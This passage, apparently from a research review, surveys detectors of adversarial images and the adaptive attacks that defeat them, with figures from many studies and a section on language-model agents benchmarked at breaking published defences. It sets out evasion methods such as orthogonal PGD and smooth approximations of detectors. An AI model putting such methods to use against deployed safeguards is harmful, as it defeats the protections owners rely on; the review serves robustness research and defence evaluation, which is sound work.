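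Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three moves: from ResNet18 to ResNet34, from ResNet34 to ResNet18, and from ResNet18 to MobileNetV2. The images came from CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another set of labelled photographs. All four attacks targeted the detector and the classifier together, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They compared GraphRectify with a detector of the same design trained from scratch on the new backbone, and with direct transfer, in which the old detector receives the new backbone's nodes without further training. The table gives the average ROC-AUC for each move.

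| Move | Direct transfer | Trained from scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to ResNet34 | 44.4 | 85.5 | 87.9 |
| ResNet34 to ResNet18 | 31.1 | 88.3 | 90.0 |
| ResNet18 to MobileNetV2 | 14.1 | 78.1 | 85.0 |
| All three | 29.9 | 84.0 | 87.7 |

Direct transfer fails between the two ResNets even though they produce the same number of features at each stage, so matching dimensions are not enough for a detector to transfer. The result for MobileNetV2 is less informative because its features don't fit the old conversions. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used random conversions instead, and no detector could be expected to work with those.

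The paper's explanation for the scores below 50% is that the new backbone doesn't preserve the old one's ranking of images. The attacks may also be responsible. Each attack tries to lower the detector's score for an adversarial image, and against a weak detector it can push that score below those of clean images. Reversing the ranking wouldn't help, because the attacker could then raise the score instead.

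GraphRectify's gain over training from scratch depends on the dataset and the amount of labelled data for the new backbone. Each cell in the next table gives the AUC for GraphRectify, then for the detector trained from scratch.

| Share of training data | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82.6 / 86.7 | 56.4 / 72.7 | 90.3 / 77.1 | 76.4 / 78.9 |
| 5% | 93.3 / 91.0 | 75.8 / 80.2 | 94.4 / 83.8 | 87.8 / 85.0 |
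| 10% | 94.3 / 91.6 | 81.9 / 82.1 | 94.7 / 83.0 | 90.3 / 85.6 |
| 25% | 94.2 / 90.5 | 86.9 / 82.4 | 94.3 / 83.4 | 91.8 / 85.4 |
| 100% | 93.2 / 88.8 | 87.0 / 84.0 | 95.4 / 82.1 | 91.8 / 85.0 |

With only 1% of the data, GraphRectify does worse on average than starting again, even though reuse might be expected to help most when new data is scarce. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that there are too few examples to fit the conversions and corrections reliably. GraphRectify's overall advantage of 3.7 points comes entirely from the house numbers in SVHN, where it leads by about 12 points. It leads by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and trails by 2.7 on STL-10.

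The detectors trained from scratch hardly improve when the data available to them rises from 5% to 100%, and on CIFAR-10 they get slightly worse. The short training may explain this. On CIFAR-10 they trained for five rounds of at most 2,560 images each, out of 42,000 available. The original detector had already trained for ten such rounds before GraphRectify's five began. An owner with plenty of data could train for longer, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

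Two partial versions of GraphRectify help explain its gain. One keeps the frozen graph detector and trains new conversions, but leaves out the corrections. The other keeps the corrections but replaces the old backbone's nodes with zeros. Both have an average AUC of 81.9%, below the 84.0% from training from scratch. Reusing the graph detector therefore didn't help on its own in these tests. The gain appeared only when the detector could also use the old backbone's features for the same image. It may come as much from having a second network as from knowledge carried over from the old detector, particularly since an attacker then has to deal with both networks. A detector trained from scratch on the features of both backbones would separate the two explanations, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far didn't include one.

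This dependence also makes GraphRectify harder to use. The old backbone no longer classifies anything, but it has to process every image for as long as the detector is in service. Adapting the detector also takes labelled images, because the PGD attack used in training requires each image's correct class. At the default threshold, GraphRectify was correct on 70.8% of images, compared with 66.5% for training from scratch, so an owner would probably need to choose a new threshold as well.

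Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested only convolutional networks and say that transformers would need a different way of forming the nodes. They also reduced every image to 32 × 32 pixels, including the 96 × 96 STL-10 photographs, so the results provide no evidence about larger images. To avoid running the old backbone, they propose training a smaller network to reproduce its nodes, but they haven't yet tried this.

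## How well do detectors that transform the image meet all three demands?

A detector that uses only class probabilities avoids GraphRectify's problem of converting features from one network to another. It can alter an image slightly, run the classifier again and measure how much the answer changes.

Attacks that search for a small change usually leave the image just past a class boundary, so a blur, a small rotation or random noise is quite likely to move it back across. A clean image usually keeps its label under the same treatment. An attacker can still change that label with a small step in the right direction, but random perturbations are unlikely to be in such a direction, as *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) points out.

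### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi built a well-known detector on this idea in *Feature Squeezing*. Their ImageNet version works as follows:

1. Reduce the colour depth from 8 bits to 5, so that each colour value has 32 possible levels instead of 256. The detector multiplies the value (on the 0-to-1 scale) by 31, rounds to a whole number and divides by 31.
2. Make a second version of the original image by replacing each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 window.
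3. Make a third version with non-local smoothing, which averages patches that look alike even if they are some distance apart.
4. Run the classifier on the original and on all three versions. For each version, add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original's. This L1 distance runs from 0 to 2.
5. Flag the image if the largest of the three distances exceeds a threshold.

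Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of a sample of clean images exceed it, which requires no adversarial examples. But they used adversarial examples to choose the squeezers, trying several combinations and keeping the one that detected the most overall.

The L1 distance is twice the share of probability that moves from some classes to others. On MNIST the threshold is 0.0029, so the detector flags an image when about 0.15% of the probability moves. The threshold is 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 1.21 on ImageNet, so more than half of the probability has to move. Squeezing often changes the model's output on clean photographs but hardly changes it on clean digits.

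Rounding nearly erases a faint attack on MNIST, because most pixels are close to black or white and a one-bit filter sends them back there. On photographs, much of the attack can survive rounding. Suppose that an attack adds 0.008 to every value and the detector rounds to 4 bits, which gives steps of about 0.067. A value of 0.40 stays at 0.40 after rounding, with or without the attack. A value of 0.43 rounds down to 0.40, but the attack raises it to 0.438, which rounds up to 0.467. If the values are spread evenly between the steps, about one in eight will cross to the next step, so the average change is still 0.008, mixed with a great deal of rounding noise. Reducing the colour depth of photographs therefore probably works much as random noise does, by perturbing the image and checking whether the label changes.

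The detector caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, where the classifier was MobileNet. It wrongly rejected 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3% of clean images, respectively. The ImageNet rate exceeded the 5% target, perhaps because the samples were small. Each attack started from 100 photographs, and half of the resulting images were for testing.

A stricter threshold makes a detector miss many more adversarial examples. When Xu and colleagues lowered their detector's false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 4.9% to 1.3% to compare it with MagNet, its detection rate fell from 84.5% to 61.9%.

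### Random noise and the distance to a boundary

Huang, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, use noise directly. Their detector makes 50 copies of the image and adds different Gaussian noise to each. For every copy, it measures the relative fall in the probability F of the class c that the classifier gave the original image:

r = (F(x) − F(x + noise)) / F(x)

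It then summarises the 50 results by 17 quantiles, from the 10% point to the 90% point in steps of five percentage points. A support vector machine, trained on clean images and one kind of attack, uses these numbers to classify the image.

Huang and colleagues also calculate when the noise should work. Assume that the class boundary near the image is flat and lies at distance d from the adversarial image. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every input value, its component towards the boundary also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. A single copy therefore crosses with probability p = 1 − Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the probability that at least one of m copies crosses is

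1 − (1 − p)^m

If each of m noisy copies has a 1/m chance of crossing back over the decision boundary, the chance that at least one does is at least 63%. With 50 copies, each has that 1/50 chance when the adversarial image is 2.05σ from the boundary. Huang and colleagues used a σ of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, which makes this distance about 0.1. They assume the boundary passes through the original image, so an attack with an L2 size of 0.1 leaves the adversarial image at most 0.1 beyond it. The noise should therefore undo attacks up to about that size. They report that detection held up to about 0.1 and then declined roughly linearly.

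The calculation shows that a label changes back, but not that the detector registers the change. If only one copy in 50 crosses the boundary, its result lies in the top 2%, above the highest quantile the detector uses, the 90% point. At least a tenth of the copies must cross to register reliably at that point, which requires a distance to the boundary of no more than 1.28σ, or 0.064. Copies that come close to the boundary without crossing also lose probability, so the detector may still have a usable signal.

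The theory also fails to explain the detector's best results. With the classifier retrained on noisy images, the detector caught 98.7% of Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 5%, although the attack had changed them by an average L2 distance of 0.29, nearly three times the theoretical limit. This is probably because the attack stops just past the decision boundary, so an image that has moved 0.29 from the original may need to move only a tiny distance to cross back.

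Huang and colleagues compared their random-noise method with feature squeezing on three datasets, without retraining any classifier. Each cell gives the ROC-AUC for random noise, then for feature squeezing.

| | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6 / 99.7 | 99.5 / 99.5 | 99.8 / 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8 / 89.7 | 98.4 / 89.8 | 95.7 / 91.6 |
| ImageNet | 91.9 / 46.1 | 91.0 / 89.8 | 86.9 / 82.7 |

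Feature squeezing was no better than guessing against BIM on ImageNet, where it changed the adversarial images a little less than the clean ones. Huang and colleagues' detector learns from examples of an attack, so it could have learned to flag unusually stable images.

### Nineteen transformations and a random forest

Li and colleagues, whose 2020 paper named the three limits together, apply nineteen transformations to each image. For each transformation, their detector records whether the label changed, as a 1 or 0, and the L1 distance between the class probabilities before and after. It therefore describes every image with 38 numbers, regardless of the image's size or the number of classes.

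Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a truck so that the classifier calls it a ship. The next table shows invented probabilities for this photograph under two transformations, with all other classes combined into one.

| | Ship | Truck | Bus | Other | Label changed? | L1 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial image | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.03 | – | – |
| After a slight blur | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.48 |
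| After a small rotation | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.10 |

The blur lowers the score for "ship" by 0.24 and raises "truck" by 0.21, "bus" by 0.02 and the remaining classes by a total of 0.01. The sizes of these changes add up to 0.48. The image's first four features are 1, 0.48, 0 and 0.10, and seventeen more transformations supply the other 34.

A random forest then classifies the 38 numbers. It consists of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the L1 change under blurring exceeds 0.3, and then votes. Feature squeezing keeps only the largest of its distances, but a forest can combine evidence from several measurements. For example, it could learn that a large change under one transformation is normal for clean photographs but suspicious together with a small change under another.

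Li and colleagues trained the forest on only two settings of one attack and tested the detector with 10,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 classifier. It caught between 98% and 99.9% of untargeted Carlini-Wagner images while wrongly rejecting 0.3% of clean ones. That false-positive rate is low for ImageNet. When the same paper re-ran MagNet, it rejected 17% of clean images. But Li and colleagues' detector caught only 81% of FGSM images and 82.8% of images from BIM, the iterative version of FGSM.

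Li and colleagues compare their detector with feature squeezing, which they report has an AUC of 94.24% on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues had reported the same figure for MobileNet, so Li and colleagues almost certainly took it from that paper rather than testing feature squeezing on ResNet-50. The two papers' detection rates can be compared in slightly more detail, although the classifiers, photographs and attack settings differ.

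| | Classifier | Clean images rejected | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MobileNet | 8.3% | 43.4% | 64.4% | 91.5–100% |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 0.3% | 81% | 82.8% | 98–99.9% |

(The feature-squeezing figures for Carlini-Wagner are for targeted L2 attacks.)

Li and colleagues' detector does better on FGSM and BIM despite rejecting far fewer clean images. If 100 of 10,000 images were adversarial, a 0.3% false-positive rate would produce about 30 false alarms, and an 8.3% rate about 825. The improvement probably comes partly from the extra transformations and partly from the forest, but we can't tell from the two papers how much each contributed.

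In *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*, Tian et al. later replaced the transformed images with a second classifier that has a transformed decision boundary. Their detector compares this classifier's responses with the original's. They report better detection than feature squeezing and local intrinsic dimensionality, especially for faint perturbations.

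### Why the cruder attacks are harder to catch

FGSM is the oldest and simplest of these attacks, but it is harder for both detectors to catch than Carlini-Wagner. Xu and colleagues call this surprising and suspect that FGSM's larger perturbations are responsible, since squeezing is suited to undoing small ones. Their ImageNet measurements can partly test this explanation.

| Attack | Average confidence in the prediction | Average L2 change | Correct label after 2 × 2 median smoothing |
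|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64% | 3.0 | 22% |
| BIM | 99.7% | 1.4 | 28% |
| DeepFool | 80% | 0.7 | 72% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, next class | 76% | 0.7 | 81% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, least likely class | 76% | 1.0 | 84% |

The last column includes some failed attacks. About a tenth of the DeepFool and next-class Carlini-Wagner images already had the correct label before smoothing. Even so, smoothing restores the correct label much more often after attacks that make smaller changes.

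Confidence explains the BIM results better than the FGSM results, because BIM images can end up deep in the wrong class. By Huang and colleagues' formula, an image one σ past the boundary would have about eight of its 50 noisy copies cross back. At two σ, about one copy would cross, and at three σ there would be only a 7% chance that any did. Confident adversarial examples also changed label less often under Li and colleagues' transformations.

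FGSM images, by contrast, have the lowest confidence in the table but still seldom regain the correct label. FGSM's single large step may move an image into a region where several wrong classes have similar scores, so that a transformation replaces one wrong label with another. That change would still help a detector that counts label changes, which may be one reason why Li and colleagues do so much better than feature squeezing on FGSM, though neither paper tests this.

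The clearest evidence on confidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who varied it while keeping the same attack. They tested a BIM-trained detector on Carlini-Wagner images from CIFAR-10. The detector caught about 95% of the images when the classifier's average confidence in the wrong label was 73%, but only 83.7% after they tuned the attack to raise that average to 97%. An attacker can make this change without knowing anything about the detector.

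*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* proposes a second test to catch such images. The test attacks the incoming image and counts the gradient steps needed to change its label. Clean images are normally easy to attack, so one that takes unusually many steps is suspicious. An adversarial image close to a boundary should fail the noise test, and one deep inside the wrong class should fail the step-count test. The paper hypothesizes that most altered images fail at least one of the two.

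Li and colleagues left PGD out of their tests because they considered it unsuited to large images. Xu and colleagues' timings make this hard to accept. BIM, which is PGD without the random start, took 0.2 seconds per ImageNet photograph and fooled MobileNet every time, while the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner took 20 to 29 seconds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends PGD as the first attack to try under an L∞ budget. Later researchers have routinely used it on ImageNet; Mumcu and Yilmaz, for example, ran it against six classifiers.

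The omission of PGD matters less because Li and colleagues tested BIM. The detector's score of 82.8% against BIM is probably a fair guide to how it would do against PGD with similar settings. That score is also one of its two lowest, so including PGD would probably have worsened the overall results.

### Attackers who know about the transformations

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about their detector and tries to give the image a chosen wrong label without being flagged. The attack succeeded on 41% of images with one way of choosing the target label, 1.43% with another and 0% with a third. After they added randomness to the detector, the 41% fell to 3%.

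The 41% matters most, because a real attacker can choose the target. An attacker who accepts any wrong label could try many targets for each image and would succeed at least as often as with the best single rule for choosing one.

The detector's random forest makes the low figures hard to interpret. Its trees apply yes-or-no tests, so a tiny change to the image usually leaves the forest's output exactly the same, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The same is true of half of the 38 features, which record only whether a label changes. An attack that follows gradients could instead try to reduce the changes in probability under the nineteen transformations, or attack a smooth imitation of the forest. Both approaches optimise a substitute for the detector's actual score, so the attack may fail on images where a better search would succeed.

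One check is to remove the limit on how much the attacker may change the image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises researchers to keep raising the limit until the attack succeeds every time. With no limit, the attacker could replace the truck with a clean photograph of a ship, and Li and colleagues' detector accepts 99.7% of clean photographs. If an unlimited attack has a 0% success rate, the search has failed. A success rate under a limit means little unless the limit is known. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) applies this check to defended classifiers and reports that unlimited PGD failed to reduce one published model's accuracy to zero. It treats this as a sign of masked gradients, which misdirect an attack without making the classifier safe.

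The adaptive test in *Feature Squeezing* fails this check. Xu and colleagues ran it only on MNIST, using an attack by He and colleagues that adds the L1 distance to the Carlini-Wagner objective. The attack could change any pixel by any amount, yet it succeeded on only 68% of images when any wrong label would do, and on 44% and 24% for two choices of target. Since a clean digit of another class would nearly always pass, the attack was evidently missing solutions. Part of the difficulty was that the one-bit filter has no useful gradient. The attack dealt with this only by restarting from random points, which might lead to an image that survived the filter.

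Xu and colleagues reasonably object that many of the successful images had changed so much that people could no longer recognise the digit. When they clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, success fell to 1% for the untargeted attack and to 0% for the targeted ones. But clipping changes after an unlimited search is a poor way to find small changes that work, and an attack that kept to 0.3 from the start might have done considerably better.

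They also show that varying the filter's cutoff at random reduced the untargeted attack's success from 68% to 17%. Optimising against three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%, although with still larger and more visible changes. An attacker could try the same approach against the method behind Li and colleagues' 3% result. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends averaging over the randomness in this way and checking that the attack works when the random choices are fixed.

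Huang and colleagues did average over their detector's noise in an adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, this raised the detection rate for BIM from 91.2% to 96.7%, which they take as evidence that the adaptation is ineffective. It could equally mean that the attack's L∞ budget was too small. The budget was 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, and an ordinary image file can't store a change that small. An attacker has to push an image further past the boundary for it to withstand noise, which requires a larger budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* asks researchers to confirm that adaptive attacks do better than all others, but this one did worse than the attack without averaging.

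In another test, Huang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and added the detector's loss to the Carlini-Wagner objective. The detector still caught 95.6% of the images, but the attacker had almost no usable information about how to change them to evade it. Huang and colleagues estimated the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, which was so slow that they tried it only on MNIST. The detector's loss varied by about 0.018 between runs on the same image. The pixel changes were far smaller than that, so the estimated gradient was mostly random variation, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

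These tests show that the transformations make attacks harder, but not how often a competent attacker would succeed. The reported attack success rates are best read as minimums.

### Size, attack and model

These detectors come closer to meeting the demand about image size than the other two. Feature squeezing has a detection rate of 85.9% at 224 pixels a side and 84.5% at 32, though it rejects more clean images at the larger size. Its performance drops sharply from MNIST to CIFAR-10, even though their images are nearly the same size. Huang and colleagues' AUC for Carlini-Wagner falls from 95.7% on CIFAR-10 to 86.9% on ImageNet, but the classifier and the number of classes also change. Li and colleagues report the strongest results at 224 pixels.

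The experiments show that the methods work at this size after fitting. Xu and colleagues chose new squeezers and a new threshold for each dataset, and none of these researchers tuned a detector on small images and then used it unchanged on large ones. Computation may become a problem for larger photographs. Feature squeezing runs the classifier four times per image, Li and colleagues' detector runs it 20 times, and Huang and colleagues' runs it 51 times.

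These detectors are only partly independent of the attack. A forest trained on two settings of one attack still caught more than 80% of FGSM and BIM images with ResNet-50, and at least one of those two attacks must have been new to it. That is good generalisation for a supervised detector, but roughly one image in five or six gets through, and these attacks take little compute. The weakness is known to arise because any attack that pushes an image well past the boundary will produce a stable label.

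All three detectors are model-independent in the sense that they use only the classifier's outputs. Huang and colleagues' detector also catches attacks made on other networks. They trained it on FGSM with ResNet-20 as the protected classifier, then tested it on images made to fool two substitute networks. For six of the seven attacks, it caught at least 96% of the images that also fooled ResNet-20. For JSMA, which changes few pixels, it caught 79% of such images from one substitute and 52% from the other.

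Replacing the protected classifier is harder. When Li and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with other networks, the false-positive rate rose from 0.3% to 5.8% with ResNet-152 and 3.6% with VGG16, while detection of FGSM fell from 81% to 71.3% with ResNet-152 and 61.6% with VGG16. The detector accepts any classifier's probabilities as input, but the forest uses numerical cutoffs, and a change that is unusual for one network may be ordinary for another. In the earlier example of 10,000 images with 100 attacks, false alarms would rise from about 30 to about 570 with ResNet-152. The owner would want to refit the forest, which is easier than refitting a feature detector but requires adversarial examples for the new classifier.

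Huang and colleagues' method reaches its highest detection rates only when the protected classifier is retrained with noisy images, which lowers its accuracy on clean images by 1 to 3 percentage points. Without retraining, detection of Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 falls from 98.7% to about 77%. They say the method can be applied to any model without knowing its details, but an owner who can't retrain the model gets only the lower detection rate. Feature squeezing needs only a new threshold for a new classifier, but it is the weakest at detecting FGSM and BIM.

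## What remains when the attacker knows about the detector?

Most of the detection rates so far come from attackers who ignored the detector. Security requires a harder test, because the designer fixes the detector's features and threshold before it goes into service, and an attacker who learns them can study them for as long as necessary. The attacker needs only one image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. The designer can't have trained on the attack that produces this image, because the attacker tailors it to the finished detector.

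According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), only the stated threat model, such as a limit on the change to each pixel, should restrict an adaptive attack. A repaired defence should be tested against a new attack. The paper also suggests running many attacks and counting the best one for each image. If one attack evades a detector on half of the images and another evades it on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

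Li and colleagues tried to test detection against an attacker who knew about the detector, and GraphRectify attacked the detector and classifier together for the same purpose. How much these tests prove depends on how good the attacks were.

### What ten detectors cost an informed attacker

When Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker full knowledge of the ten detectors in their 2017 study, all ten failed. Attack success rates were so high that they hardly distinguish the detectors, and the extra distortion needed to evade each one is a better measure of what it added. The table gives the average L2 distance between original and adversarial images, with and without each detector.

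| Detector | Images | Without it | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring the image before classification | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.05 | None |
| Adversarial retraining (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
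| Side network (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | – | 1.1 | About fivefold |

The side network forces an attacker to change the image 34% more. If the change is spread evenly over the image, this raises it from about 0.8 brightness levels per value to 1.0, which nobody would see. On MNIST, the kernel density detector raised the necessary change from 19 levels to about 35, where people begin to notice. But the same detector doesn't work on CIFAR-10, even against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

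Adversarial retraining adds a class for adversarial images to the classifier. An attacker who knows this faces an ordinary classifier with eleven classes instead of ten, and has one more class to avoid. A separate detection network poses much the same problem, because the classifier and detector together behave like one larger network. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors built from neural networks were the least effective of all. On CIFAR-10, the extra class and Gong and colleagues' separate network each increased the distortion an attacker needed by less than 5%.

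Results against a zero-knowledge attacker can be a poor guide to results against one who knows about the defense. Blurring corrected the label on 80% of adversarial MNIST images from a zero-knowledge attacker. But an attacker who knew about the blur could treat it as the network's first layer and fool the network with no extra distortion.

Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that was not completely broken. To evade it, an image has to keep its wrong label whichever units the detector switches off, which they found about as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never seen. The change needed on CIFAR-10 rose to about five brightness levels per pixel value, which they still judged imperceptible. They considered randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

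The choice of baseline can also make a defence look better than it is. Bhagoji and colleagues proposed a classifier that uses only the first few principal components of each image. With 25 components, the attacker needed nearly three times as much distortion to fool it as with all 784. But both versions used a simple fully connected network, and almost any unprotected convolutional network was harder to fool than either.

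### How a poor attack flatters a detector

The dropout detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images in Carlini and Wagner's first attack, and a less persistent evaluator might have reported this as evidence of security. The attack failed because of its objective, the quantity it tries to minimise. The objective combines several aims, such as a small change and a wrong label, and gives each a weight. The measure of dropout uncertainty was calculated from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single weight worked throughout. With a better-scaled objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

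*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) describes a related fault, called perturbation waste. Suppose a detector flags any image that scores above 0.5. A search that adds the two aims together may reduce the score to 0.01, far lower than necessary, and use up its whole budget while the classifier still gives the correct label. The attack then fails, although the same budget divided differently might have been enough. The paper's own attack avoids this waste by working on whichever aim is still unmet.

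Imbalanced gradients can also weaken attacks on ordinary classifiers. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of work on robustness testing, reports that an attack that corrects for them did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Even AutoAttack, a standard test, can therefore overestimate robustness.

An attack may also fail for lack of useful gradients. The steganalysis detector of Liu et al. relies on counts of pixel differences. A tiny change to the image usually leaves every count the same, so gradients don't show how to change the image to evade the detector. The counts still respond to larger changes, and Bryniarski and colleagues evaded the detector by using a smooth approximation of the counts.

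Randomness causes a third kind of failure. If a detector adds different noise each time, an attack that considers only one draw may produce an image that works only for that draw. Talluri reports that this problem, together with incorrect gradients, had inflated the results of diffusion purification, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a generative model. Once researchers calculated the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly, the defence collapsed, even in versions that took a majority vote over several runs.

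### The record since 2017

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test by 2020, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To find out whether these tests had become good enough, they chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them.

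The original tests of the thirteen defences often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Other tests used objectives that did not properly represent success, so even a perfect search might have returned a failed attack. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They reduced most of the defended classifiers to the accuracy of a baseline model. They don't claim that the ideas behind the defences are worthless, and say that some versions may improve robustness.

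Only some of the thirteen defenses were detectors. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* proposes one that combines a noise test with a step-count test. Tramèr and colleagues evidently found images that pass both. They also report that many detectors accept an adversarial image whose internal features match those of a clean image from another class. The match leaves little for a detector to find if it relies on those features.

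Bryniarski and colleagues later attacked four detectors that nobody had broken. The honeypot detector adds weaknesses to the classifier during training that are meant to attract attacks and make them leave a recognisable pattern. Dense-layer analysis trains a second network on activations inside the classifier. The other two were the sensitivity detector of Tian et al. and the simpler version of Liu et al.'s steganalysis detector.

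The table shows how often an attack both produced the wrong label the attacker chose and escaped detection. The "original tests" column comes from the designers' own experiments. The percentages of clean images rejected are for two possible thresholds.

| Detector | Images | Original tests | ε = 0.01, 5% of clean images rejected | ε = 8/255, 5% rejected | ε = 8/255, 50% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
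| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense-layer analysis | CIFAR-10 | At most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Tian et al. | CIFAR-10 | At most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

In the last column, the threshold is so strict that the detector rejects half of all clean images. Every detector accepted more than half of the adversarial images, so they looked more normal to the detectors than clean images did. At the smaller budget, dense-layer analysis did somewhat better and limited the attack to 44%.

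Tian et al. had reported an AUC of at least 95% on every attack they tried, but their detector still failed against an attack that took it into account. Doing well on held-out attacks therefore doesn't mean a detector will withstand an informed attacker.

The extra pixels of larger images had helped the steganalysis detector against attackers who ignored it, but they didn't help against an attacker who used the same statistics. However, Bryniarski and colleagues simplified the detector by replacing its final classifier with a small neural network. They left out the more elaborate version, which they expected to be only marginally better, so its resistance to such an attack is untested.

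More recently, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages, using images at their original resolution. The defences try to remove a perturbation instead of detecting it, but two of them, JPEG compression and random noise, resemble the transformations in some detectors. Accuracy was 40.0% with compression and 39.6% with noise against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, and fell to 8.3% and 12.1% against one who did. The samples were small, with 60 cases in the first test, but the differences are well outside the margins of error. The attack averaged over only two draws of the noise at a time, so an attack that averaged over more might do even better.

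Nicholas Carlini is an author of the 2017, 2020 and 2021 studies, so they are less independent than work by three separate groups. But the attacks are easy to check, because anyone with the detector can run it on the finished images. The designers of the honeypot detector and of dense-layer analysis confirmed that the images evaded their detectors. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth didn't reply.

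### Can AI agents carry out these tests?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. Their reasoning rules out a fixed program, but not an AI agent that reads each defence's code and writes a new attack for it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents built on language models can break defences against adversarial examples. It includes 51 working implementations of published defences, some of which reject suspicious images, and 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. The agent receives the code, a limit on the perturbation and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half of its original value. The next table combines results from the first version of the paper, from March 2025, with those from the final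 version, from later that year.

| Agent's language model | Course exercises broken | Published implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Most of the agents' difficulties had little to do with security. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent failed on 40 of the 51 published implementations. On 20 of those, it never got the defence running in a usable form. It failed on another nine because it couldn't obtain gradients, and on nine more because the gradients were useless for finding adversarial examples. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't contain.

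An agent's failure to break a defence is therefore poor evidence that the defence is secure. A success is much better evidence of weakness, although Carlini and colleagues warn that some of their implementations were simplified or had poorly chosen settings. The totals also combine detectors with other defences, so they don't measure how well agents do against detectors alone.

These scores all come from models released in 2024 or 2025, and current models can probably do better. The agents in the first version cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so cost is unlikely to stop a designer from running one many times before publishing, or an attacker from doing the same.

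Automating a test doesn't make it a good one, however. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) has agents audit medical models, with FGSM as the main gradient-based test of robustness. The honeypot detector would have scored very well in a similar audit. Bryniarski and colleagues measured its AUC against FGSM at 99.4%, but their own attack evaded it every time. Talluri's software instead checks a defence for misleading gradients before running attacks that need a lot of computation. He reports that 92% of its warnings were correct, but this figure doesn't measure how many faulty cases it missed.

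### The defenders' replies

One response is to train the detector on attacks designed to evade it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) treats this as a contest in which the attacker keeps changing the images and the defender keeps adjusting the detector, and it includes Bryniarski and colleagues' attack. This should help against the attack used in training, but the detector still hasn't seen other adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on an attack that often fails leaves a model exposed to stronger ones. They also found that combining such training with many of the defences they examined gave less robustness than the training alone.

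Another response is to make evasion easier to detect. *Attack as Defense* (2021) detects adversarial images by how easy they are to attack again, and acknowledges that an attacker can evade it by making the classifier more confident in the wrong label. This requires a large distortion, which the paper proposes to catch with a second detector. But the attacker can take the second detector into account too. The failure of the noise and step-count tests in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* shows that an adversarial image can pass two complementary checks. The combined detectors need to be tested against an attack on both before their designer can claim that they work.

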